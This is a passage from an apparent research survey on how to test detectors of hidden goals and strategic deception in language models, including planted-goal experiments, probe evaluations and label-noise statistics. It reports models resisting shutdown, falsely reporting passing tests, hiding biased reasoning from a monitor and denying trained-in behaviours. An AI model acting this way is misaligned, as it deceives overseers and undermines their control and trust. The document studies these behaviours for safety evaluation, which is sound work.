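A researcher can distinguish the two possibilities by putting the model in an unfamiliar situation, much as one might move the water in a rat's maze. Suppose a user mentions that she loses interest in people who are warm to her and keeps going back to those who are blunt. A model with the affectionate habit should stay warm, while a model with the goal of making her attached should become blunter. The model might also become blunter just to suit her, so the researcher should compare it with the untrained model.

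The documents were enough to produce the behaviour in models that had not yet seen example conversations to copy, which is some evidence against a simple reflex. The finished models don't provide this evidence, because they had seen example conversations during the concealment training. The documents were about PRISM-4, and the system prompt in the tests tells the model that it is PRISM-4, so the model may be playing a character it has read about. This makes no difference under MEG, which measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the goal would persist if the system prompt changed.

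Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that models which confessed before the concealment training were aware of their hidden behaviour. However, the models that confessed most readily had been trained on documents describing that behaviour, and most of the models trained on conversations did not confess reliably. This pattern fits recall of the training text at least as well as self-knowledge, so the confessions don't settle whether the models were aware. Whether the denials the models later learned count as strategic deception is a separate question.

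### Building and reporting a planted-goal test

1. **Define the goal and the test for it before training.** Keep some situations out of the training data in which the usual behaviour would defeat the goal. If the model doesn't adapt to them, label it as having a habit.

2. **Plant the goal in several ways.** Include one version that mixes the goal into normal post-training, and one distilled from a DPO-trained teacher, which is much cheaper. Use more than one base model.

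3. **Make a matched negative for every positive.** It should have the same base model, training method, amount of data and style of text, but no planted goal. For integrated DPO, a rerun of the normal DPO stage will do. If the negatives are all untouched base models, a detector can succeed by recognising fine-tuning.

4. **Match the strength of the behaviour on new prompts.** Report the rate with the trigger, without the trigger and before training, along with the judge's error rate. Matching the increase over the untrained model is better than matching the raw rate when the behaviour is rare.

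5. **Look for damage and accidental behaviours.** Test knowledge, conversation and reasoning style, and read a sample of transcripts. Fix bugs and retrain the models before running the detector.

6. **Hide the answers from whoever runs the detector.** This includes whether a given model has a planted goal at all. Run the same investigation with chat alone, and with a fixed set of the model's answers, to see what the detector adds.

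7. **Score the detector separately from the investigator.** Record whether its raw output contained the evidence, and whether the investigator reached the right conclusion.

8. **Report detection and false alarms for each training method.** An average of 50% could mean 50% everywhere, or 90% on models trained on documents and 10% on integrated ones. State whether the detector needed a reference model, and give the number of separately trained models as well as the number of runs, since 16 investigations of one model still test only one model.

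## Labelling behaviour that was not planted

A planted goal comes with a record of the training that put it there. When a model misbehaves without such training, a researcher can see only what it did and has to work out why. The best-studied case is strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. To apply this label, the researcher has to decide what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception in language models, considers strategic deception harder to measure than false output because measuring it requires detecting goal-directedness.

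Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined the test cases other researchers had used and concluded that the field lacks examples that can be labelled with confidence.

### Reflex or strategy

A stick insect fools predators, but only because of the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner into thinking it needed the toilet. It may have intended this, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on as before, the whining is probably a conditioned response. A poker player, by contrast, would stop bluffing if she thought her opponent had seen her cards.

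The same ambiguity arises with a model that other researchers trained to process loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another made a decision from the summary. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise.

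The model may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have learned a reflex for harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect the latter because the training environment was so narrow, but they say this needs investigation. If a researcher labels these summaries "strategic deception" when they result from a reflex, a detector that correctly ignores them will be scored as wrong.

### Role-play or intent

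MASK is a benchmark of honesty in language models. In one of its prompts, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. An incident has occurred that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.

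Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see prompts from MASK, and from a control set drawn from real applications, in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than the control set. Since a yes-or-no question might be leading, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever wrote each prompt. It guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer very often for MASK prompts and rarely for the real ones. This is suggestive, but a model that calls a scene unrealistic when asked may not have considered whether it was realistic while playing the part.

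A model may also say something false because it is following an instruction. An early version of one dataset asked questions about dangerous biology, told the model that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and required a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A wrong letter from a model that knows the answer looks like a lie, but the explanation defeats the purpose of lying. The model may have been looking for a way to refuse within the required format, or it may have been trying to deceive the user and been unable to leave out the explanation.

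### A lie or a changed belief

Researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues tested that assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When Gemini then says it is Qwen, it contradicts what it says without the prompt, so researchers who make this assumption would label the answer a lie.

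The researchers think the prompt telling Gemini it was Qwen really changed its belief about its identity. After a MASK conversation, the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always made Gemini identify itself correctly. But Gemini models told that they were Qwen kept the new identity unless the researchers questioned them at length with convincing evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the message worked again.

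Smith and colleagues take this last result as evidence that Gemini was not merely obeying its system prompt. That doesn't follow, because the message cancels an instruction to pretend, and the plain prompt contains no such instruction. A model that still represented itself as Gemini but strictly followed its system prompt would have produced the same results. One of the four prompts also told the model what to say about its background. The answer "I am Qwen" could therefore be a sincere mistake, a lie or obedience, and these experiments don't show which.

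### Labelling falsehoods instead of deception

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. One is to ignore intent and label any statement that the model believes to be false. Such statements are much easier to produce, and a detector for them could expose a deceptive model when it answers follow-up questions. The detector would miss misleading but true statements, and researchers would still have to establish what the model believes.

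Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give three conditions, any one of which is enough to count a model as believing something:

- The text it has received contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool's output.
- It makes the statement once the researcher removes some pressure to deny it.
- It has done well on training data that it could learn only by taking the statement to be true.

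Evidence in the text is the only kind that can be checked without knowing anything about the model, so they built their training set mainly from cases with that kind of evidence. The set has 163,016 transcripts, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using another language model's judgement as the standard.

Probes trained on this set reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, where an agent has instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 97.7%. In a harder test, two models both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

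No monitor could have done that from the visible answers. But training had planted the goal in only one of the models, so the probe might be responding to the goal's familiarity rather than to lying. One way to check is to have the model with the goal admit to it. The probe's score should drop if it detects lying and stay high if it detects familiarity.

### Reading the label from written reasoning

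If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user, there is usually little doubt about the label, since the text reveals both the belief and the motive. Smith and colleagues consider this way of labelling sound for the models of 2025. But any deception the model doesn't write down gets labelled "honest". If every positive example contains explicit talk of deceiving someone, a detector that recognises only such talk will get a perfect score, and the test won't show whether it can detect unstated deception.

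In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to lie about a hidden behaviour and used the models' reasoning to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said. They then compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, while detectors using activations or token probabilities had medians of 0.50 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this gap to how they selected cases, which favoured a detector that reads reasoning.

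The written reasoning can also be wrong about why a model did something. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its reasoning it cited the show's success. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

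This method has become less reliable since Smith and colleagues wrote. They could argue that complex deception would probably leave a written trace, because models were much less capable without written reasoning. But Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models are becoming more capable without it, and that developers have repeatedly put training pressure on the reasoning by accident. They compare their probes with monitors that read only actions because they expect future models' reasoning to become harder to monitor. Cooney and colleagues add that this could happen if models get better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Researchers can still label a transcript "deceptive" if it contains a written plan to deceive, but they can no longer label it "honest" just because it lacks one. A cautious researcher would leave transcripts without such a plan unlabelled unless she had other evidence.

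### Training the belief into the model

A researcher can't be sure what a model believes just because she fine-tuned it on documents that assert some fact and then trained it to deny the fact. Smith and colleagues initially hoped this procedure would work, but fine-tuning on documents doesn't always implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Checking whether it did takes the same methods as checking any other belief, and once the model has been trained to deny the fact, she can't check by asking it.

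Cooney and colleagues looked for beliefs that also affect other tasks. One of their models learned to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". On unfamiliar tasks of this kind, their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the planted gender 78% of the time. An earlier model from another group, also meant to assume a female user, assumed a male one 23% of the time.

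They also surveyed seven families of existing models, including AuditBench, and found limited evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. When earlier detectors failed to find lies in these models, their results may have been correct.

The check is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Demonstrating a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a verified test set contains only lies that some method can already uncover and leaves out those that are hardest to detect.

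### Natural cases, and the hope that detectors generalise

Another option is to study deception where it arises naturally, especially in agents. When a chatbot contradicts itself, the contradiction doesn't show which statement it believes, but an agent's actions can contradict its words and so provide evidence of what it believes. However, natural behaviour usually has many possible explanations. Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in such settings, though they still recommend studying these settings.

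The last workaround is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can find out whether it does without labelled examples of strategic deception, though they don't predict that it will fail. Even with such examples, the cases may not share an internal cause. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a certain kind of attack without having any internal feature that represents it.

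Evidence from less ambitious transfers is mixed. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors separated truthful answers from instructed lies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the range fell to 0.53 to 0.72 for lies the models told without instruction. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of these uninstructed lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence of a broken detector, because the lies the detector missed were subtle. Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop in the median balanced accuracy of one standard probe, from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on their trained liars.

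Hollinsworth and colleagues then used more varied training data and larger probes, and got good results in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. At least some of the earlier failures therefore came from the detectors, not from a missing signal. But more data won't help if it all shares a confound. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), deception probes respond to negation, writing style, how probable the text is, and scenarios that merely involve deception. Some gave reversed answers when a feature that had been correlated with lying was correlated with honesty instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes built for particular types of deception ranked among the top three for their own type in only 8 of 16 cases.

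### Inferring the label from changes in behaviour

Smith and colleagues' main constructive suggestion is to put the model in closely related situations, change what it has reason to believe, and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Suppose a coding agent finishes a job with one test still failing and reports that all tests pass. A reviewer will use the report to decide whether to accept the work. The agent may have overlooked the failure, or it may end every job with the same sentence. It may have read its instructions as a demand for a clean report, or it may want the work accepted and expect the lie to help. The researcher runs four variants of the task, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of false reports:

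| Explanation | Original task | Failure shown prominently | Reviewer will also read the test log | Prompt says to report any failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Often | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Habit | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Misread instructions | Often | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Strategy | Often | Often | Rarely | Often |

If the agent makes false reports in 25, 24, 6 and 23 of 30 runs, the pattern fits strategy best but doesn't prove it. The agent might instead have a learned reflex to be honest whenever someone mentions checking. A further variant could test between the two explanations by telling the agent that the reviewer has already accepted the work. A strategic agent would then have no reason to lie, but an agent with the reflex could still lie because nothing would trigger its honesty.

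None of the variants here can distinguish an agent that wants its work accepted from one playing a dishonest employee, because a convincing character would also stop lying when the lie couldn't work. The difference may not matter for a monitor that has to stop bad work from being accepted, but it does matter for predicting what the agent will do in a different role.

### A real dispute about motives

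Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used this approach on shutdown resistance. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of tasks. Palisade tried increasingly firm instructions to allow shutdown, ending with "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

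Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. The model's reasoning suggested that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and it stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers told it in the prompt that complying took priority. They concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance.

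A comment on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives another explanation for the same results. The model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not find this compelling enough to override an explicit order. The equivalent in the coding example is a strategist that lies when its instructions don't rule it out, but stops when told to report failures. It would produce "rarely" in both of the last two columns, a pattern that isn't in the table. Variants can only separate explanations the researcher has thought of, and the researcher has to specify how strong the motive is in each one.

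Models also respond to details that should not matter. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Because such details can change behaviour, a single rewording is weak evidence about motives, and each variant needs to be tested with several wordings.

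### Many variations at once

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) applied the approach on a large scale. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six factors were strategic, including whether the model's goals conflicted with the humans' and whether the bad action would achieve anything. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

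They measured each effect by how much it multiplied the odds of bad behaviour. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by less than 1.2, although both are rises of four percentage points.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. When giving the model a goal, or a conflict with humans, had a clear effect, behaviour changed in the expected direction in 92% of cases. Whether the action would work made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. This factor comes closest to testing for strategy, but the researchers often presented it more subtly than the goal conflicts, and they don't know what the models believed about it.

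A large effect in the expected direction can also have an innocent cause. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email about a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which is reasonable.

When bad behaviour is rare, researchers can easily mistake chance for an effect. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model, each with a true misbehaviour rate of 5%, and runs each one 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one version will show misbehaviour in three or more runs. If she picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, and she may conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour.

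Rerunning the original would correct for luck, but not for wording that happens to work only with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested changes to their environments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They think this protects their comparisons between factors, but not inferences about ordinary use from environments designed to produce bad behaviour.

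### Testing tools on counterfactual experiments

The result of an experiment like this can serve as a label. Karvonen and colleagues used such labels to test interpretability tools. They asked whether a tool's output helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, not whether it gives the true cause of a behaviour, which is usually unknown.

Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find out what drives it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function that adds a minimum to a random number. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. This error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs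 from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the rest. Each rate comes from 30 responses, so the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. Chance alone would almost never produce a measured change of 50, but a real change of 30 could be measured as 15. They also reran the experiments and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that did not reproduce.

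A predictor model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could use a tool that reads Gemma's activations up to five times. Besides activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, the tools included a natural-language autoencoder, which produces a written description of an activation. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims:

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
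|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, for different numbers of tool calls, and for the full set of 4,433 claims before filtering.

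The tools changed 8% to 16% of Opus's answers, so the predictors were not simply ignoring them. Most changes were towards "the edit will have no effect", which improved accuracy on false claims but reduced it on true ones. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found that the output explicitly stated the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims.

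A description can look accurate and still mislead. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch and filled in the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly attributed the name to Gemma having thought of one.

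All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of models with planted quirks. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a topic absent from the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The causes of natural behaviour are usually already in the conversation, and the auditor needs to know which part mattered. Success on planted goals is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on natural ones.

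Asking the model itself gave no advantage either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of these experiments on themselves and on each other. Given the same training data, each model predicted the other's results as well as the other did.

The study covers only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses and whose cause can be isolated by editing the prompt. The predictors could not change the prompt or the activations, because doing so would have amounted to running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a score was achievable. The tools all read activations, and a method that traces computations through the weights might do better. The most important limitation for a detector of goals is that a cause such as a misleading variable name is not a motive. A comparable test for goals would use edits that change what the model stands to gain.

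### What changes when the question changes

Asking "what would it do if Y changed?" instead of "does it have goal X?" gives researchers a label they can measure. Others can repeat the experiment without first agreeing on a definition of a goal. Smith and colleagues apply Dennett's predictive view of goals to beliefs as well. On that view, the answers to every question of the form "what would it do if Y changed?" would capture everything about the system's goals, but any real test answers only a few of them.

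A few answers can fit several motives. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a new model that interferes with shutdown less often than its predecessors. It may care less about its own survival, or it may have become more reluctant to interfere with any process that humans have set up. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every variant of the shutdown test, but different behaviour when the threat to the model looks nothing like a shutdown. A detector trained and tested only on shutdown variants could have learned to detect either motive. Researchers should therefore test it on kinds of change absent from its training, such as a plan to replace the model.

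Developers may be unable to make the most important changes. For example, they would like to know what a model would do if it were certain that nobody could stop it. They can tell the model this, but it may not believe them. In Järviniemi and colleagues' environments, the Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they were being tested, and the strategic factors affected how often they did so. A label from such an experiment records what the model does when told that Y has changed, which may differ from what it would do if Y really changed.

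When researchers can run the experiment, they hardly need a detector. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and present their test as a proxy. The better a tool predicts the results of experiments that can be run, the more trust it deserves on questions nobody can check.

How much trust a detector needs depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". A detector would satisfy the weak hope if it predicted harmful behaviour better than a reader of the transcript could, even if it responded to something other than the goal. The strong hope also requires an estimate of how often the detector misses a goal the model has. Counterfactual experiments can provide that estimate only if their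 results can be linked to that goal.

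## Calculating what imperfect labels can show

Researchers normally estimate how often a detector is wrong by comparing its outputs with labels. If some of the labels are also wrong, the comparison shows only how often the detector and the labels disagree, which can be far from the detector's true error rate.

### The range of possible error

Let m be the share of examples on which the detector and the labels disagree, e the share of labels that are wrong, and s the share on which the detector and the label are both wrong. For a yes-or-no property, a detector that disagrees with a wrong label is right. This happens on e − s of the examples, so the other disagreements, m − (e − s), are the detector's own mistakes. Adding the mistakes it shares with the labels gives

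true error = m − e + 2s

The researcher measures m. Even if she knows e, she doesn't know s, which can be as large as e. The true error therefore lies in this range:

|m − e| ≤ true error ≤ m + e

The table shows the range for some invented values:

| Disagreement with the labels (m) | Wrong labels (e) | True error of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 to 10% |
| 5% | 30% | 25 to 35% |
| 30% | 5% | 25 to 35% |
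| 30% | 30% | 0 to 60% |

The detector in the second row would normally be reported as 95% accurate, but it is wrong at least a quarter of the time because it agrees so closely with inaccurate labels.

The width of the range is twice the smaller of m and e. In the smallest MDPs, if a researcher defines the property by how a policy was generated, e is 0 and the measured disagreement is the true error. As the test systems become more realistic and she has to rely on training records or judges, e rises. Detectors also tend to do worse on more realistic systems, which raises m. The range widens because both m and e rise.

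Sometimes there is a rough estimate of e. The judge that Szablewski and colleagues used for the Italian-food quirk disagreed with 11% of the labels used to test it. If e is 11%, a detector that disagreed with that judge on 10% of examples could have a true error rate between 1% and 21%.

More often, e is unknown, because measuring it requires the ground truth that the labels were meant to replace. Hollinsworth and colleagues' estimate, for example, relied on another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that many learning algorithms need an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, and that researchers can estimate one from the data if the errors are random. But errors in goal labels are unlikely to be random, because if a training method produces habits instead of goals, every "goal" label based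 on that method is wrong.

The value of e also depends on the definition of the property. A researcher who can't settle on one definition can still calculate the range for each candidate.

### Mistakes the detector shares with the labels

Suppose a detector is 90% accurate, the yes-or-no labels used to test it are 80% accurate, and their mistakes are independent. The detector and the labels agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), so the detector appears to be 74% accurate. A second detector that matches the labels exactly, including their mistakes, appears to be 100% accurate, but its true accuracy is 80%. A researcher who chose the detector with the higher score would therefore choose the less accurate one.

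Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two classifiers accept the same false claim. The same formula works for a detector with error rate d and labels with error rate e:

s = d × e + ρ × √(d(1 − d)) × √(e(1 − e))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second depends on ρ, the correlation between the two sets of mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent. For the 90% detector and the 80% labels, s = 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of 0.28 raises the detector's apparent accuracy from 74% to 81%, while its true accuracy stays at 90%.

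Detectors often make the same mistakes as the labels used to test them, because they learn from labels of the same kind. A simple detector can't learn to predict wrong labels that are scattered at random, so its score will understate its accuracy. But it can learn errors that follow a pattern, and repeating them will raise its score on the held-out labels.

Relabeling some examples by a different method can help find shared mistakes. Where the old and new labels differ, exactly one of them is right. If the detector nearly always agrees with the old labels in these cases, either it has learned their mistakes or the new labels are worse. Examining those examples closely may show which.

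### When the property is rare

Wrong labels do the most damage when few systems have the property. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models have some goal. The labels have a sensitivity of 90% (the share of models with the goal that they mark positive) and a specificity of 95% (the share of models without it that they mark negative). The detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels.

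| | Labelled positive | Labelled positive and flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with the goal | 90 | 81 |
| 9,900 models without it | 495 | 49.5 |
| All models | 585 | 130.5 |

The detector catches 90% of the models that have the goal, but it flags only 130.5 of the 585 models labelled positive, so it appears to catch only 22%. Most of the apparent misses are models wrongly labelled positive.

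Making the labels more sensitive barely helps. Even if the labels had a sensitivity of 100%, the detector would still appear to catch only 23%. Increasing their specificity to 99.9% instead would raise the figure to 82%. For a rare goal, a researcher should therefore put most of her effort into checking the positive labels.

Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe a similar problem on a farm where one of 118 cattle had tested positive for tuberculosis. From this they estimated that about 1% of the herd was infected. A follow-up blood test had a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 96.5%, but another animal in that herd that tested positive on it would have only a 20% probability of being infected.

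Negative results are easy to overrate for the same reason. If 1% of models have a goal, the claim "this model lacks the goal" is 99% likely to be true before anyone runs a detector. If half of them have it, a negative result from the detector above makes the claim 90% likely, which is below the 95% in Cooney and colleagues' strong hope. Anyone making such a claim should state the probability they assumed before running the detector.

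### Correcting for known error rates

Medical researchers have long had to work with tests that make mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates how common a condition is from the share of positive results. That share combines true and false positives:

share positive = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

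In the example above, 5.85% of models had positive labels. The correction gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 1%, the true rate. It corrects the rate for the whole group, but doesn't show which of the 585 positive labels are wrong.

It also requires good estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey is consistent with any prevalence from 0 to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, which is based on only 32 people known not to have HIV, one of whom tested positive.

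*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a language model grades other models' answers. The correction makes the most difference when positive results are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those figures, the correction lowers a measured rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a measured rate of 20% at 20%.

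The correction can also fail completely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge whose specificity on one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. The corrected rate was zero or less, because no formula can recover defects from a judge that reports none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

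The main difficulty for goal detectors is that error rates measured on other systems must also hold for the systems under study, a property Edwards and colleagues call transportability. A researcher can measure a detector's sensitivity on models with planted goals, but its sensitivity may be much lower for goals that arose naturally.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a company's models and has a specificity of 95%. If its sensitivity is 90%, as it was on planted models, the corrected prevalence is 5.9%. If its sensitivity to natural goals is only 20%, the corrected prevalence is 33%. The detector flags the same models in both cases, so its results can't show which figure is right. A difference in sensitivity this large is quite possible, given how much readability varied with the training method in Szablewski and colleagues' planted models.

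The formula gives one useful limit even without labels. If a detector does better than chance, its false-alarm rate can't exceed the share of systems it flags. If such a detector flags 2% of the models tested, its specificity on the tested set must be at least 98%.

### Estimating the error rates without a reference

Medical researchers sometimes have several imperfect tests and no reliable one to check them against. In such cases they can use the Hui–Walter model, which requires giving two tests to everyone in two populations. The model has six unknowns: the prevalence in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Each population divides into four groups: people who test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second or neither. The groups' shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent. Two populations therefore provide six independent frequencies,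 enough to solve for the six unknowns.

For example, the share of a population that tests positive on both is

Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and p is the prevalence in that population. As *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains, the model makes three assumptions. The prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent. This last condition means that, among people who all have the disease, or who all lack it, the result of one test says nothing about the result of the other.

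If the third assumption fails, useless detectors can look perfect. Suppose two detectors respond only to undertraining, so they always agree, and they flag 60% of the models in one group and 20% in another. The Hui–Walter model then gives both detectors a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, and puts the prevalence of goals at 60% in the first group and 20% in the second. These figures are correct for undertraining, but nothing in the calculation connects them to goals.

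Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, show how this kind of error affects real data. They studied three hearing tests given to 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known. With three tests, one population is enough, because there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. They estimated the unknowns without using the true status, then compared the estimates with the truth:

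| | Estimated by assuming independence | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| Specificity of the three tests | 87%, 87%, 69% | 60%, 64%, 46% |
| Probability of impairment if all three tests are positive | 99% | 63% |

The tests tended to make the same mistakes. The model attributed any agreement between them to the condition itself, so it overestimated the accuracy of all three.

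The data can't reveal this problem when there are only three tests, because estimating the unknowns uses all seven frequencies. Four tests leave some information over, but it doesn't help much. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) reports simulations in which the standard checks found the dependent pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged an independent pair as dependent 50% to 65% of the time.

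Treating one imperfect test as the truth is also a mistake. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* and found that it made the other tests' specificity look at least 10 percentage points too low. They recommend adding terms for dependence between tests even when researchers aren't sure it exists. But each term adds an unknown, so the model needs more tests, more populations or outside information.

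Pepe and Janes make the more basic objection that a test's accuracy isn't well defined if nobody has defined the condition it tests for. This objection applies directly to goals. The calculation produces a sensitivity for whatever makes the tests agree, and researchers still have to find out what that is.

### Could two probes be independent?

Two probes trained on the same activations are very unlikely to meet the independence condition, because they have the same inputs and usually learn from the same labels. If the activations contain a clear trace of undertraining, both probes can learn to use it.

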